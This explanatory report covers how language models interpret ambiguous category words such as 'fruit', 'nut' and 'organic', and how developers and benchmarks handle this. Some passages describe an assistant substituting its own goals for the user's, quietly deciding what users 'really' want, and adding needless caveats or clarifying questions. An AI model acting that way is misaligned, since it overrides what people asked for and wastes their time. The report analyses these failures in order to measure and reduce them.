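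### What prompting and training change

Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably stop it from reading too literally. Cao and colleagues tested prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked what the speaker thought or intended. The share of errors that were literal readings rose by 1 to 4 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and fell by 1 to 6 when the prompts asked about the speaker. Asking about the speaker also raised average accuracy on the sitcom dialogue by about 3 points in English and 6 in Chinese.

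Some of the literal errors became other errors, such as a wrong guess about what the speaker implied. The advice also slightly lowered the overall accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had little room to improve. Although such a prompt can help a weak model find an implied meaning, it may lead a strong model to look for one that isn't there.

In the number-word study, the most helpful prompt was a worked example about a toaster that considered only what toasters normally cost. It raised the correlation with people's interpretations to between 0.60 and 0.77. A fuller example that also covered the speaker's goals reached only 0.56 to 0.60. For the lunch box, reminding the model what children normally eat might similarly help more than explaining how conversation works.

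A different approach is to tell the model what kind of reply the user probably wants. Someone who writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" wants help but has only described a problem. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 prompts that implied a request for information, a request for guidance, or a feeling the user wanted acknowledged. They generated replies with and without a short description of the relevant type, using models that are now old, and asked 84 people to rate the replies.

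The description improved ratings of both relevance and quality, by an average of 0.07 to 0.40 points on a five-point scale, depending on the type of prompt and the measure. In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies and chose the one written with the description 67.6 percent of the time. That figure is a poor guide to replies in general because the researchers used only ten pairs, drawn from cases where the earlier ratings had differed sharply.

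Hota and Jokinen had supplied the description themselves, so the gain shows that models do better when told what the user wants, not that they can work it out themselves. When 51 people sorted the 30 prompts into the three types, two people agreed on average only about 61 percent of the time. A system that automatically added such descriptions would sometimes add the wrong one.

Park and colleagues instead tried to teach models the reasoning itself, without human-written examples. The training works like this:

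1. The model writes short situations, each with a question about what someone meant and an answer. It rates them and throws away the weaker half.
2. It answers the remaining questions with an extra instruction to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else.
3. The researchers keep the answers that the model judges correct and train it on them with the extra instruction removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
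4. In a final round, the model tries the questions again and gets a reward for answers that pass its own check.

The comparison in step 2 is the one that favored the apple over the tomato in the Rational Speech Act example.

On three benchmarks scored for accuracy, the training raised Qwen3 14B's average by 5.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of the available human scores. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. When the researchers replaced the comparison with a general instruction to reason about meaning in the same training, the average gain was about 3 points. So more than half of the improvement came from general practice in reasoning about meaning, and the comparison added the rest.

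On one of the benchmarks, errors from literal or surface readings fell from 30 to 15, and errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22. Another model categorized the errors, but on a sample it agreed with human labelers about as often as they agreed with one another. Errors in which the model inferred more than the text supported did not fall. The training therefore made the model less literal but no better at recognizing when an inference goes too far, which was also the difficulty with Lisa.

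### Developers' descriptions of literal models

Several developers say their newer models follow instructions more closely than earlier ones. In a 2025 guide, Anthropic told developers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the way earlier models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. OpenAI's 2026 guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, lists as an improvement that the model "interprets prompts in a literal and thorough manner".

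Reading instructions literally is often useful. A company that asks for replies under 400 words, with no bullet points, doesn't want a longer list just because it might seem friendlier. But a model can follow stated limits closely without choosing an odd meaning for a word. For example, it could list exactly ten fruits, as asked, and make all ten suitable for a child.

The change can still cause trouble for people who relied on a model to fill gaps in their prompts. The technology site i-SCOOP says that prompts that worked well on Claude Opus 4.6 may give slightly wrong results on Opus 4.7, because the newer model is less likely to guess what was left out. This outside account does not include a controlled comparison.

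The descriptions have also changed between releases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, but it does not call the newer model literal. It suggests a prompt that lets the model state reasonable assumptions and continue. Waiting for confirmation is closer to caution than to over-literal reading, since the model has recognized that the request is unclear.

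None of these descriptions show how often models read instructions too literally. Developers write such guides to help customers adjust their prompts, and they call a model "more literal" than its predecessor without giving a rate for either. The guides are also mainly for people who build products, who write longer and more careful instructions than a parent asking for help with a packed lunch.

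User complaints would have a similar limitation. A screenshot of an assistant recommending raw eggplant for a school lunch would show that the mistake can happen, but not how often it does. People have little reason to post a sensible list of grapes and apples, and a funny mistake may spread widely after happening once. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of requests.

### From irony to fruit

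The benchmarks in this section test irony, implicature, exaggeration and gaps in instructions. None of them tests whether a model gives *fruit* its everyday or its botanical meaning, so applying their results to category words is an inference. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of datasets for testing how models use context, also has no heading for choosing between the everyday and technical senses of a word. It groups the field under headings such as implicature, speech acts and social pragmatics.

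The argument for the inference is that both tasks depend on the speaker's purpose, so a model that misses why someone mentioned a warm kitchen may also miss why a parent mentioned a lunch box. The kettle study also found that a model can have the relevant facts and still not use them.

The main argument against the claim that models read instructions too literally is that "literal" is less clear for a word with two established senses. "Wonderful" has one literal meaning, and an ironic speaker departs from it. A cook who uses "fruit" in the culinary sense is also speaking literally. A model that suggests okra when asked for a fruit for a lunch box has chosen the wrong literal meaning, or chosen the botanical sense and ignored the lunch box, rather than chosen a literal meaning over an implied one.

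A preference for familiar meanings would help the parent, because the everyday sense of *fruit* is more familiar. Wu and Xiao's models tended toward familiar meanings, while Keng and Sun's medical model tended toward technical ones. A model's answers to questions about irony would not show which preference it has.

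## When an assistant should choose a meaning, state its assumption or ask

An assistant that has worked out which meaning of *fruit* is more likely could still be wrong. It can act on that meaning without comment, act on it and mention the other, or ask before acting. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how they want their models to handle unclear requests. The documents don't give numerical thresholds, so a developer still has to decide how sure the assistant must be to act without asking.

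### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal.

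They also separate what people ask for from their reasons for asking and the standards they assume. The parent with the lunch box asks for ten fruits, wants the child to eat them, and assumes none will need cooking. Listing raw eggplant meets the request but not the parent's goal or assumption. If the assistant replaces half the fruit with cheese because children need protein, it is pursuing its own goal instead of the parent's.

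Askell and colleagues tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. A second dictionary meaning can't be enough to make an ambiguity genuine, or Claude would have to ask about nearly every noun.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions. That assumption favors the everyday meaning of *fruit*.

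A robust answer works under either meaning. Cooks and botanists both count grapes, orange segments and peach slices as fruit, so a list of them would be robust. An assistant that can give such an answer often doesn't need to choose a meaning, but this approach fails when the user wants specifically the items on which the meanings differ, as a biology teacher might.

OpenAI asked for more caution when the assistant acts on a user's behalf. It gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file because the assistant misunderstood. If the user's goals are unclear, the assistant should minimize irreversible harm. Asked to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it can offer to archive them instead.

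The same document warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. One of its examples suggests a way to ask less often. An assistant booking a business trip to London lists the dates, the budget and its assumption about non-stop flights in one message and asks the user to approve them together.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

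Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the change as understanding what people want rather than following instructions word for word. That summary omits a warning quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgment for the user's. An assistant would make that mistake if a user asked for botanical fruits and it quietly left out the ones that taste bad raw.

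The revision also adds a section on context, which covers earlier conversations and stored memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, lists several of its rules:

- The model shouldn't use a piece of context merely because it is available.
- It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. A parent who wanted botanical fruits for science day in May shouldn't get okra in a lunch-box list in June.
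- A preference that the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction from the same person or from someone with more authority.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for example, should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The bank example is open to that complaint, since almost any careful person would check. It offers little guidance on a shopping order in which one cheap item is doubtful.

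OpenAI also changed its rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before, so that users now can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a Claude model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. If a shopper now explicitly tells an assistant to buy things without checking first, the assistant has less reason to insist on asking.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In OpenAI's own evaluation of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That overall score covers different matters, including honesty and high-risk requests, so it doesn't show how often a model asks a clarifying question when it should.

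### Four responses and what they cost

Suppose a user asks for ten fruits and the everyday meaning is likelier. The assistant has four possible responses:

1. Use the everyday meaning and say nothing about the other.
2. Use the everyday meaning and add a sentence about the botanical one.
3. Give both lists.
4. Ask which meaning the user wants.

Rough numbers make it easier to compare how much each response inconveniences the user. This example assigns 10 points of inconvenience to a wrong list, 1 to reading an added sentence, 2 to reading a second list and 3 to answering a question. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. The silent answer scores zero if the assistant guessed right, so its average score is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by 10. The other three responses score the same whichever meaning the user had in mind, assuming for now that one sentence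 is enough to correct a wrong guess.

| Response | Average cost at a 5% chance of the botanical meaning | Average cost at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday list only | 0.5 | 3 |
| Everyday list and a sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Both lists | 2 | 2 |
| Question | 3 | 3 |

The two responses are equally good when the less likely meaning has a 10 percent chance, so the assistant should answer plainly at 5 percent and add a sentence about that meaning at 30 percent. The same calculation applies when the scientific meaning is the more likely one. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the phrase "for my botany worksheet" raised the chance of the botanical meaning to 77 percent, so the assistant should give botanical fruits. The remaining 23 percent is still enough to justify a sentence about the everyday meaning.

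A sentence such as "Botanists would also count cucumbers and okra" is enough for someone who wanted a couple of botanical examples, but someone who wanted ten has to write again. If writing again adds a penalty of 2, the sentence has an average penalty of 1.6 when there is a 30 percent chance that the user meant the other category. Adding it is then better than saying nothing once that chance exceeds 12.5 percent, rather than 10. At 50 percent, its average penalty is 2, the same as for giving both lists. Giving both is therefore mainly useful for near ties and for answers short enough to fit together in one sentence.

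A question is never the cheapest response to this request, because the user can put a wrong list right with another message. The result changes if the assistant is placing an order that it can't undo and a mistake costs 100:

```
Order without asking:       0.05 × 100      = 5
Order, then add a sentence: 0.05 × 100 + 1  = 6
Ask first:                                    3
```

Stating the assumption is now worse than saying nothing, because the user reads it after the assistant has placed the order. Asking is the best choice even though the assistant is 95 percent sure of the meaning, and it remains the best choice unless the chance of a mistake falls below 3 percent.

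This assumes that the user reads the question. If half of users approve orders without reading it, half of the mistakes get through, and asking costs 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which is more than ordering without asking. If an assistant asks about every banana, users could stop reading its questions and miss the important one.

### A grocery app, a botany tutor and a chemistry question

A shopper tells a grocery app to "add some fruit for the week". The store already has a fruit section, and hardly anyone shops by botanical category, so the assistant can add apples and bananas without comment. It doesn't need to ask first, because the shopper will see the basket before paying and can correct it.

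Suppose a shopper whose weekly order includes apples and tomatoes tells an assistant, "Take the fruit out of my weekly order." Keeping the tomatoes by mistake wastes some money, but removing them by mistake may leave the shopper without dinner. If the shopper can still edit the order, the assistant can remove the apples, leave the tomatoes and mention that it left them. If the order is about to become final, the assistant should ask before making the change.

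In a botany tutor, a word like "fruit" is more likely to have its botanical meaning. The developer may even have specified this, for example by telling the assistant always to use botanical terms. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow even unusual instructions from a business if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, as a new employee would. The tutor can therefore call a cucumber a fruit without explaining the kitchen meaning each time. But a pupil who asks the same tutor which fruit to bring to a class picnic is probably thinking about food, so the tutor could suggest grapes, which are fruits in both senses.

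If a user asks whether carbon dioxide is an organic compound, the assistant doesn't need to mention farming, because "organic" clearly has its chemical meaning when used with "compound". The assistant should answer that chemists usually don't classify carbon dioxide as organic. Although the meaning is clear, it should also say that the category's boundary isn't exact.

The question "Is urea organic?" has no nearby word, such as "compound", to show which meaning is intended. A chemist would say yes and an organic grower would usually say no. The assistant should give both answers, since they fit in one sentence and asking which meaning the user intended would take about as long. If a grower asked the assistant to order urea fertilizer, a mistake could put the farm's organic certification at risk, so the assistant should ask what the fertilizer is for.

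### A nut-free snack

Suppose a parent asks an assistant for a nut-free snack to send to school. Botanists use *nut* only for certain hard-walled dry fruits, such as hazelnuts and chestnuts. That excludes peanuts, which are the seeds of a legume, and almonds, which are the seeds of a fruit related to the peach. An assistant that used the botanical meaning could recommend peanut butter cookies, which could kill a child with a peanut allergy.

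People usually think of the technical meaning as the narrower or more careful one, but here it includes food that the everyday meaning excludes. American food-labeling law, another technical source besides botany, treats peanuts and tree nuts as separate allergens, so a product described as containing no tree nuts may still contain peanuts.

The parent almost certainly doesn't mean the botanical sense. But the assistant doesn't know whether the child must avoid peanuts, tree nuts or both, or whether the school has its own rule. It could ask, or it could leave out peanuts and all tree nuts, which is safe in every case. Plenty of snacks remain, so the extra caution is little trouble for the parent.

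The assistant can't see the packet, so it should still add a sentence telling the parent to check the label for traces of nuts. If a severe reaction counts as 100,000 on the scale used above and an extra sentence counts as 1, the sentence is worth adding even if it prevents only one reaction in every 100,000 replies. The sentence about botanical fruits fails the same test for most lunch-box requests.

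### Whether models ask at the right time

The scoring in Bila and colleagues' block-building game shows what a model loses by asking at the wrong times. With 10 points at stake either way and a question costing 5, a builder should ask unless it is more than 75 percent sure. If a builder always gets the structure right after asking, three simple strategies would score as follows on each speaker's 12 incomplete instructions:

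| Strategy | Points with Pia, who is predictable | Points with Lisa, who often isn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

In practice, GPT-5.1 came close to never asking and Gemini 2.5 Pro to always asking.

Developers can't yet rely on a model's confidence to determine when it should ask a question. GPT-5.1 was less confident with Lisa but still didn't ask her any questions, and in Wu and Xiao's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence didn't help identify its wrong answers. Developers may do better to base questions mainly on how serious a mistake would be. An assistant can often tell that an order is final, or that someone has an allergy, even when it can't tell how likely it is to have misunderstood.

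Pia and Lisa were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how real users react to clarifying questions, but developers have some evidence from their customers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. A second update that month cut back on phrases such as "If you want…", which an assistant might well use to offer a list of botanical fruits too. The notes give no figures, and people who send feedback may be unusually irritated, but the updates are a reason to consider whether an added sentence will annoy users.

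The notes also say that GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start of a long task, and that the user can correct the plan while the model works. The model can state its assumption there, for example "using fruit in the botanical sense", and users who agree don't need to reply. This helps only if the user is watching, so it can't replace a question before a final purchase.

### The case for each default

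An assistant needs a default meaning for requests with little context. The best argument for the everyday meaning is that people who want the technical one usually know that the word has both. A botanist who wants okra on a list of fruits can ask for "botanical fruits", but a parent who wants grapes may not know that "fruit" needs explaining. It is fairer to expect the person who knows about the ambiguity to clarify. The argument is weakest for pupils, who may copy a question from a worksheet without noticing that it uses a technical term.

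One advantage of using a technical meaning is that other people can check the result. Two botanists will agree on how to classify a cucumber, whereas ordinary speakers change their minds about borderline items. A fixed criterion also gives every user the same answer, which matters when several people rely on one document. But a word often has more than one technical meaning, as *fish* does in biology and in the fishing trade, and defaulting to the technical meaning doesn't settle which one to use. The technical meaning can also be the dangerous one, as in the example of the nut-free snack.

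The case for always asking is stronger than it first seems, because only the user knows what they meant, and a question doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of how likely each meaning is. That estimate may be badly wrong, since a developer rarely knows how many of its users are botanists. In the block-building game, always asking would have scored 120 points and never asking 80.

The odds are different for everyday requests. If 50 of every 1,000 people who ask for fruits mean the botanical sense, and each misunderstanding counts as 10 units of inconvenience and each question as 3, then answering everyone in the everyday sense causes 50 × 10 = 500 units, while asking everyone which sense they mean causes 1,000 × 3 = 3,000. Answering without asking would still cause less inconvenience if the estimate of 50 were several times too low. In its first Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI told the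 assistant to ask clarifying questions "when necessary", according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, and a request for a list of fruits seldom makes one necessary.

The everyday meaning is therefore the best default for a general assistant. The assistant should use a different meaning if a worksheet, a contract or a developer's instruction points to one, and it should ask if the consequences could be serious or permanent.

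If the assistant asks "Do you mean fruit in the botanical or the culinary sense?", the parent has to know the distinction that caused the trouble. "Do cherry tomatoes count?" is easier to answer, but the answer resolves fewer cases.

### Whether a silent answer misinforms the user

Some people will object that an assistant that always follows everyday usage leaves its users ignorant. A parent could ask for fruit every week for years and never learn that a pumpkin is a fruit. A teacher might say that an assistant that knows this should say so, especially since the explanation takes two seconds to read.

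The usual reply is that an unrequested correction fails the task. The parent wanted a list, and the list wasn't a claim about botany, so leaving out pumpkin didn't make it false. Two seconds is also an underestimate, because the same argument would justify adding a sentence about strawberries, another about rhubarb and a third about whether an apple's flesh comes from the ovary.

This reply is right about the lunch box, but it doesn't cover every silent answer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug. The programmer probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Likewise, the botany of pumpkins doesn't matter to a child's lunch, but an assistant should mention it to a pupil who writes "pumpkins are vegetables, so they have no seeds" in a biology report.

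A shopper who asks for organic vegetables "because they're grown without any pesticides" has also made a mistake that affects the purpose of the request, since organic farmers may use some pesticides, mostly natural ones. If the assistant lists organic vegetables without mentioning this, the shopper may buy them for a false reason. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and this request contains one, unlike a request for "ten fruits for a lunch box".

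When someone asks directly whether a tomato is a fruit, an assistant should explain both the botanical and everyday meanings, because the person wants to know about the classification. It should also explain both when a user is about to correct someone else. If a parent writes "my son's teacher says cucumbers are fruit, help me write a note telling her she's wrong", the assistant should explain the botanical meaning before helping with the note, even if the parent is sure of the everyday one.

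## How to test whether a model adapts a category to its context

To find out which category a model uses, a tester has to give it a task, such as suggesting fruit for a lunch box, and look at what it produces. Asking "Is a tomato a fruit?" tests whether the model can recall the two senses of the word, because the question prompts it to explain them in a way the lunch-box request does not.

### Why defining a word is not enough

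In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fail to use concepts they can define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognize, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40 percent of the production and editing tasks. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing.

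These models are now old, and current ones probably do better, but the reasoning about exams still applies. A teacher can ask a pupil to define a haiku because people who can define one can nearly always recognize one. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models, so a model's correct definition of *fruit* is weak evidence about what it will include in a list of fruit.

### What existing benchmarks cover

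Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no published benchmark that tests whether models switch between everyday and technical categories. Some word-meaning benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences, which is a test of language knowledge. Other benchmarks cover irony and implied requests.

General benchmarks contain few suitable requests. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets. Fewer than 2 percent were ambiguous in the way "What is a transformer?" is.

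The framework in *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model adapts a category to its context. It measures how likely a model is to continue "Airplanes are" with "fast", then changes the context. "Red airplanes" should make little difference, "airplanes with strong engines" should make "fast" more likely, and "airplanes with broken engines" should make it less likely. The researchers tested 199 category-feature pairs on two families of open models.

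Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details such as color. The smallest model passed that comparison 71 percent of the time, and two of the larger ones passed it 95.5 percent of the time. But a helpful context such as strong engines raised the smallest model's expectation in 82 percent of cases and the largest model's in only about half. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the plain statement more firmly.

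Their framework tests which features a model gives to members of a category, not which things it counts as members. It also uses models that only continue text, which may behave differently from assistants. But its matched contexts, including an irrelevant one, would work well in a test of *fruit*.

### Choosing words and items

A tester needs words that each name at least two established categories, such as *fruit*, *fish*, *nut* and *organic*. *Natural* works only with a definition from a document or regulator, because no science has a settled criterion for it.

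For each word, the tester then picks items that belong to the scientific category or the everyday one, but not both. For *fruit*, these should include rhubarb as well as tomatoes and okra. Without rhubarb, a model could seem to adapt just by making its botanical lists longer. Apples and carrots serve as controls, since the context shouldn't change whether each is a fruit.

Context is also most likely to show an effect on disputed items. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examines choices between products that people might buy for pleasure or for use. Context changed the models' choices most when it was unclear which of the two a purchase was for.

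Testers can start with the items from the Chicago experiment on stated purposes, most of which were borderline. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* reuses the experiment's lists in Dutch. But published lists may be in a model's training data, and the tomato is such a well-known example that a model may have learned it as a special case. A good test would add less familiar items and keep some of them private.

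### Writing matched prompts

The prompts used to test a word should differ only in context. To test "fruit", for example, the tester could put a different sentence each time in front of this request: "Here's what came in today's delivery: apples, carrots, cucumbers, pears, rhubarb and tomatoes. Please make a list of the fruit."

| Context | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| None | No opening sentence |
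| Everyday purpose | "I'm planning desserts for the week." |
| Technical purpose | "I'm planning botany lessons for the week." |
| Supplied definition | "Count any part of a plant that contains its seeds as fruit." |

The prompt with no context shows the model's default. Another control, "I'm planning meetings for the week," should give the same result.

The supplied definition helps show why a model failed. If a model leaves out tomatoes in the botany prompt but includes them when given the definition, it can follow a criterion but didn't apply the botanical one without being given it. Leading models should do well in this condition, since GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the stated definitions in Wu and Xiao's redefinition task. It also kept to the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time when the prompt gave no new definition. Some definitions should match neither the cook's category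 nor the botanist's, like the European jam rule that counts carrots as fruit. Otherwise a model could succeed by switching to botany whenever the prompt includes a definition.

The request gives the model a fixed set of foods because an open request for "ten fruits" would be hard to score. Tomatoes may be missing from an open list because the model doesn't classify them as fruit, or because it listed ten other fruits first.

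Models' open answers also differ from people's for reasons unrelated to context. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares one-word answers from 105 models with older records of the first example people gave for a category. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 percent of people, but it was only 3 of 828 model answers. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer accounted for 75 percent of the models' answers and 34 percent of people's. The two procedures weren't identical, but the gap is large. Open lists are still worth collecting, since users ask for them. A tester can check them for unsuitable items, such as raw eggplant for a lunch box, without expecting the variety people produce.

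Small changes of wording have reversed models' answers in other tests, so the tester should write several versions of each request and report how much the results vary between them. The tester should also start a new conversation for each prompt, because a botany prompt could affect the answer to a dessert prompt that followed it. In the study of product choices, eight earlier examples about pleasure or usefulness influenced the next choice.

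### Collecting human judgments

The tester also asks people to make lists from the same prompts. The tester needs their answers even when the right answer seems obvious, because people may adapt less than expected, as the Chicago students did. Each person should see only one context for each word, because someone who sees both the dessert and botany prompts will probably guess the purpose of the study and exaggerate the difference.

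The number of people needed depends on what the tester wants to learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, and trained small models on judgments from different numbers of them. About ten people per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the overall split of answers, but learning which items people disagreed about took 20 to 50. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a different task, though the insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues used a similar number, about 30 people per story. With four contexts, three wordings and 40 people per prompt, testing one word would require 4 × 3 × 40 = 480 people.

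Researchers often reduce such answers to the majority view. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for keeping the full distribution of answers, because disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see a case. If 60 percent of people put avocado on a dessert list, recording "avocado: yes" would treat the other 40 percent as mistaken.

The tester should also let people say that either answer would be acceptable. Someone who has to choose may leave rhubarb off the list even if they don't think including it would be wrong. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) have people select every answer they find reasonable, which they call a response set. This would separate items people wouldn't choose from items they would object to.

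### The measures

Six measures cover the main ways a model can succeed or fail:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Context shift | The share of botany lists that include an item, minus the share of dessert lists that include it |
| Over-literal rate | The share of decisions on dessert lists that follow the botanical category where people follow the everyday one |
| Over-loose rate | The share of decisions that follow the everyday category where the prompt calls for botany or supplies a definition |
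| Distance from people | The gap between the share of model lists and the share of human lists that include an item, averaged over contexts |
| Needless caveats | The share of replies with an explanation that most people in that situation wouldn't want |
| Needless questions | The share of replies that ask what the user means when the context has already settled it |

The two error rates make sense only for items that nearly everyone (for example, at least 90 percent of people) classifies the same way within a given context. Otherwise the tester would count one side of a genuine disagreement as errors.

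A model that never explains or asks anything would score perfectly on the last two measures. The test therefore needs some prompts where saying nothing is a mistake, such as a request for a nut-free snack or an order the user can't cancel. It also needs a penalty for asking questions. In a pilot of the block-building game, Bila and colleagues let models ask without penalty, and the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. When a model asks, a scripted user can answer, so the tester can also score the final list.

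### Two invented models

In a hypothetical example, people include tomatoes in 5 percent of kitchen lists and 95 percent of botany lists. Model A always includes them. Model B includes them in 10 percent of kitchen lists and 90 percent of botany lists.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen lists with tomatoes | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Botany lists with tomatoes | 95% | 100% | 90% |
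| Context shift | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Over-literal rate | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Over-loose rate | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Average distance from people | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A test that used only botany prompts and marked tomatoes as correct would give Model A 100 percent and Model B 90 percent, ranking the model that ignores context above the one that adapts almost as much as people do. A kitchen-only test would put Model B far ahead, but a model that never includes tomatoes would score even higher, though it also ignores context. Testing whether a model adapts therefore requires comparing its answers in the two settings.

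Model A's distances are 0.95 in the kitchen and 0.05 in botany, which average 0.50. Model B's are both 0.05. On the botany lists alone, the two models are equally close to people, although one scores higher on accuracy.

To combine results across items, a tester should calculate the gap between the model's shift and people's shift for each item, ignore its sign, and then average the gaps. For the tomato, the gap is 0.90 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B. Averaging the shifts themselves would let shifts in opposite directions cancel. For example, if people include rhubarb in 80 percent of kitchen lists and 5 percent of botany lists, its shift is −0.75. Averaging this with the tomato's 0.90 gives 0.075, as if people hardly adapted.

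It also helps to group items by how much people's answers change between contexts. *ChronoCulture* (2026) does this for time periods, comparing how six models' predictions changed between two periods with how people's answers changed. The models mostly kept their predictions steady where people's answers had barely changed, but they tended to underestimate large changes. In a test of *fruit*, an average dominated by items that people classify the same way in most contexts, such as apples and carrots, could hide the same weakness.

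The tester has to sample each prompt many times because a model can answer differently on each run. With 20 replies per context, Model B's measured shift of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.19. With 100 replies, it would be about ±0.08. However, more sampling won't reveal an error in an answer that stays the same every time, such as Model A's list.

### Items on which people disagree

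Matching the split of human answers is not always the best way to serve users. Suppose 60 percent of people want avocado on a dessert list and the model can't tell which users they are. If it always includes avocado, it satisfies 60 percent of them. If it copies the human split by including avocado at random in 60 percent of its lists, it satisfies only 52 percent:

```
Always include:        0.6
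Copy the human split:  0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52
```

The model that always includes avocado is further from the human distribution but more useful. A large distance is therefore clearly a fault for items people agree on, such as tomatoes in a dessert list, but not for avocado.

For disputed items, the tester can separately ask the model what share of people would include each one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses two measures that suit such estimates. The first checks whether the model is less certain about the items that divide people, and the second compares its predicted share with the real one. A model might do well on the first and badly on the second if it correctly identified avocado as the most disputed item but estimated that 90 percent of people would include it. These estimates test what the model can report about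 people, so they can't replace the lists.

### Grading the replies

A program can check whether "tomatoes" appears in a list, but it can't easily grade a reply such as "I've left out the tomatoes, though botanists would include them," because deciding whether that remark was unnecessary takes judgment. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead.

One way to test whether a model adapts a category to its context is to write a short rubric for each prompt, as OpenAI does when it evaluates how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Each rubric states what would count as following the Model Spec in that case. For a bot that must reply with a single haiku, for example, the rubric rules out anything else, even when the user asks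 for three.

The process works like this:

1. Researchers draft prompts and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5. At least one researcher reviews each prompt for realism and each rubric for correctness.
2. They write hypothetical replies to each prompt, and people label each reply as compliant or not.
3. They score those replies with the rubric and compare the verdicts with the human labels. Where the two differ, researchers check whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.
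4. To test a model, they give its reply to GPT-5 Thinking along with the conversation, the rubric and the Model Spec. The grader scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

A rubric for the dessert prompt could require apples and pears, allow rhubarb, and rule out carrots, cucumbers, tomatoes and any explanation of botany. The tester would check the rubric on a sensible list, a list with tomatoes, and a sensible list followed by a paragraph about plant ovaries.

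Taking the median of five scores reduces the effect of random variation, which can be large. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when model graders scored the same reply ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the grader's most common score. But if a grader consistently treats the botanical definition as correct, all five scores will contain the same mistake. The grader could mark a good dessert list as incomplete for leaving out tomatoes, and so favor Model A.

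This kind of bias can be hard to rule out. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5 Thinking graded six OpenAI models, including itself, and gave itself the highest score, 89 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, scored 87 percent. The small difference may be real, but it could also arise because the grader and the model it grades interpret requests the same way. Malaviya and colleagues avoided part of the problem by never letting a model grade a comparison that included its own response.

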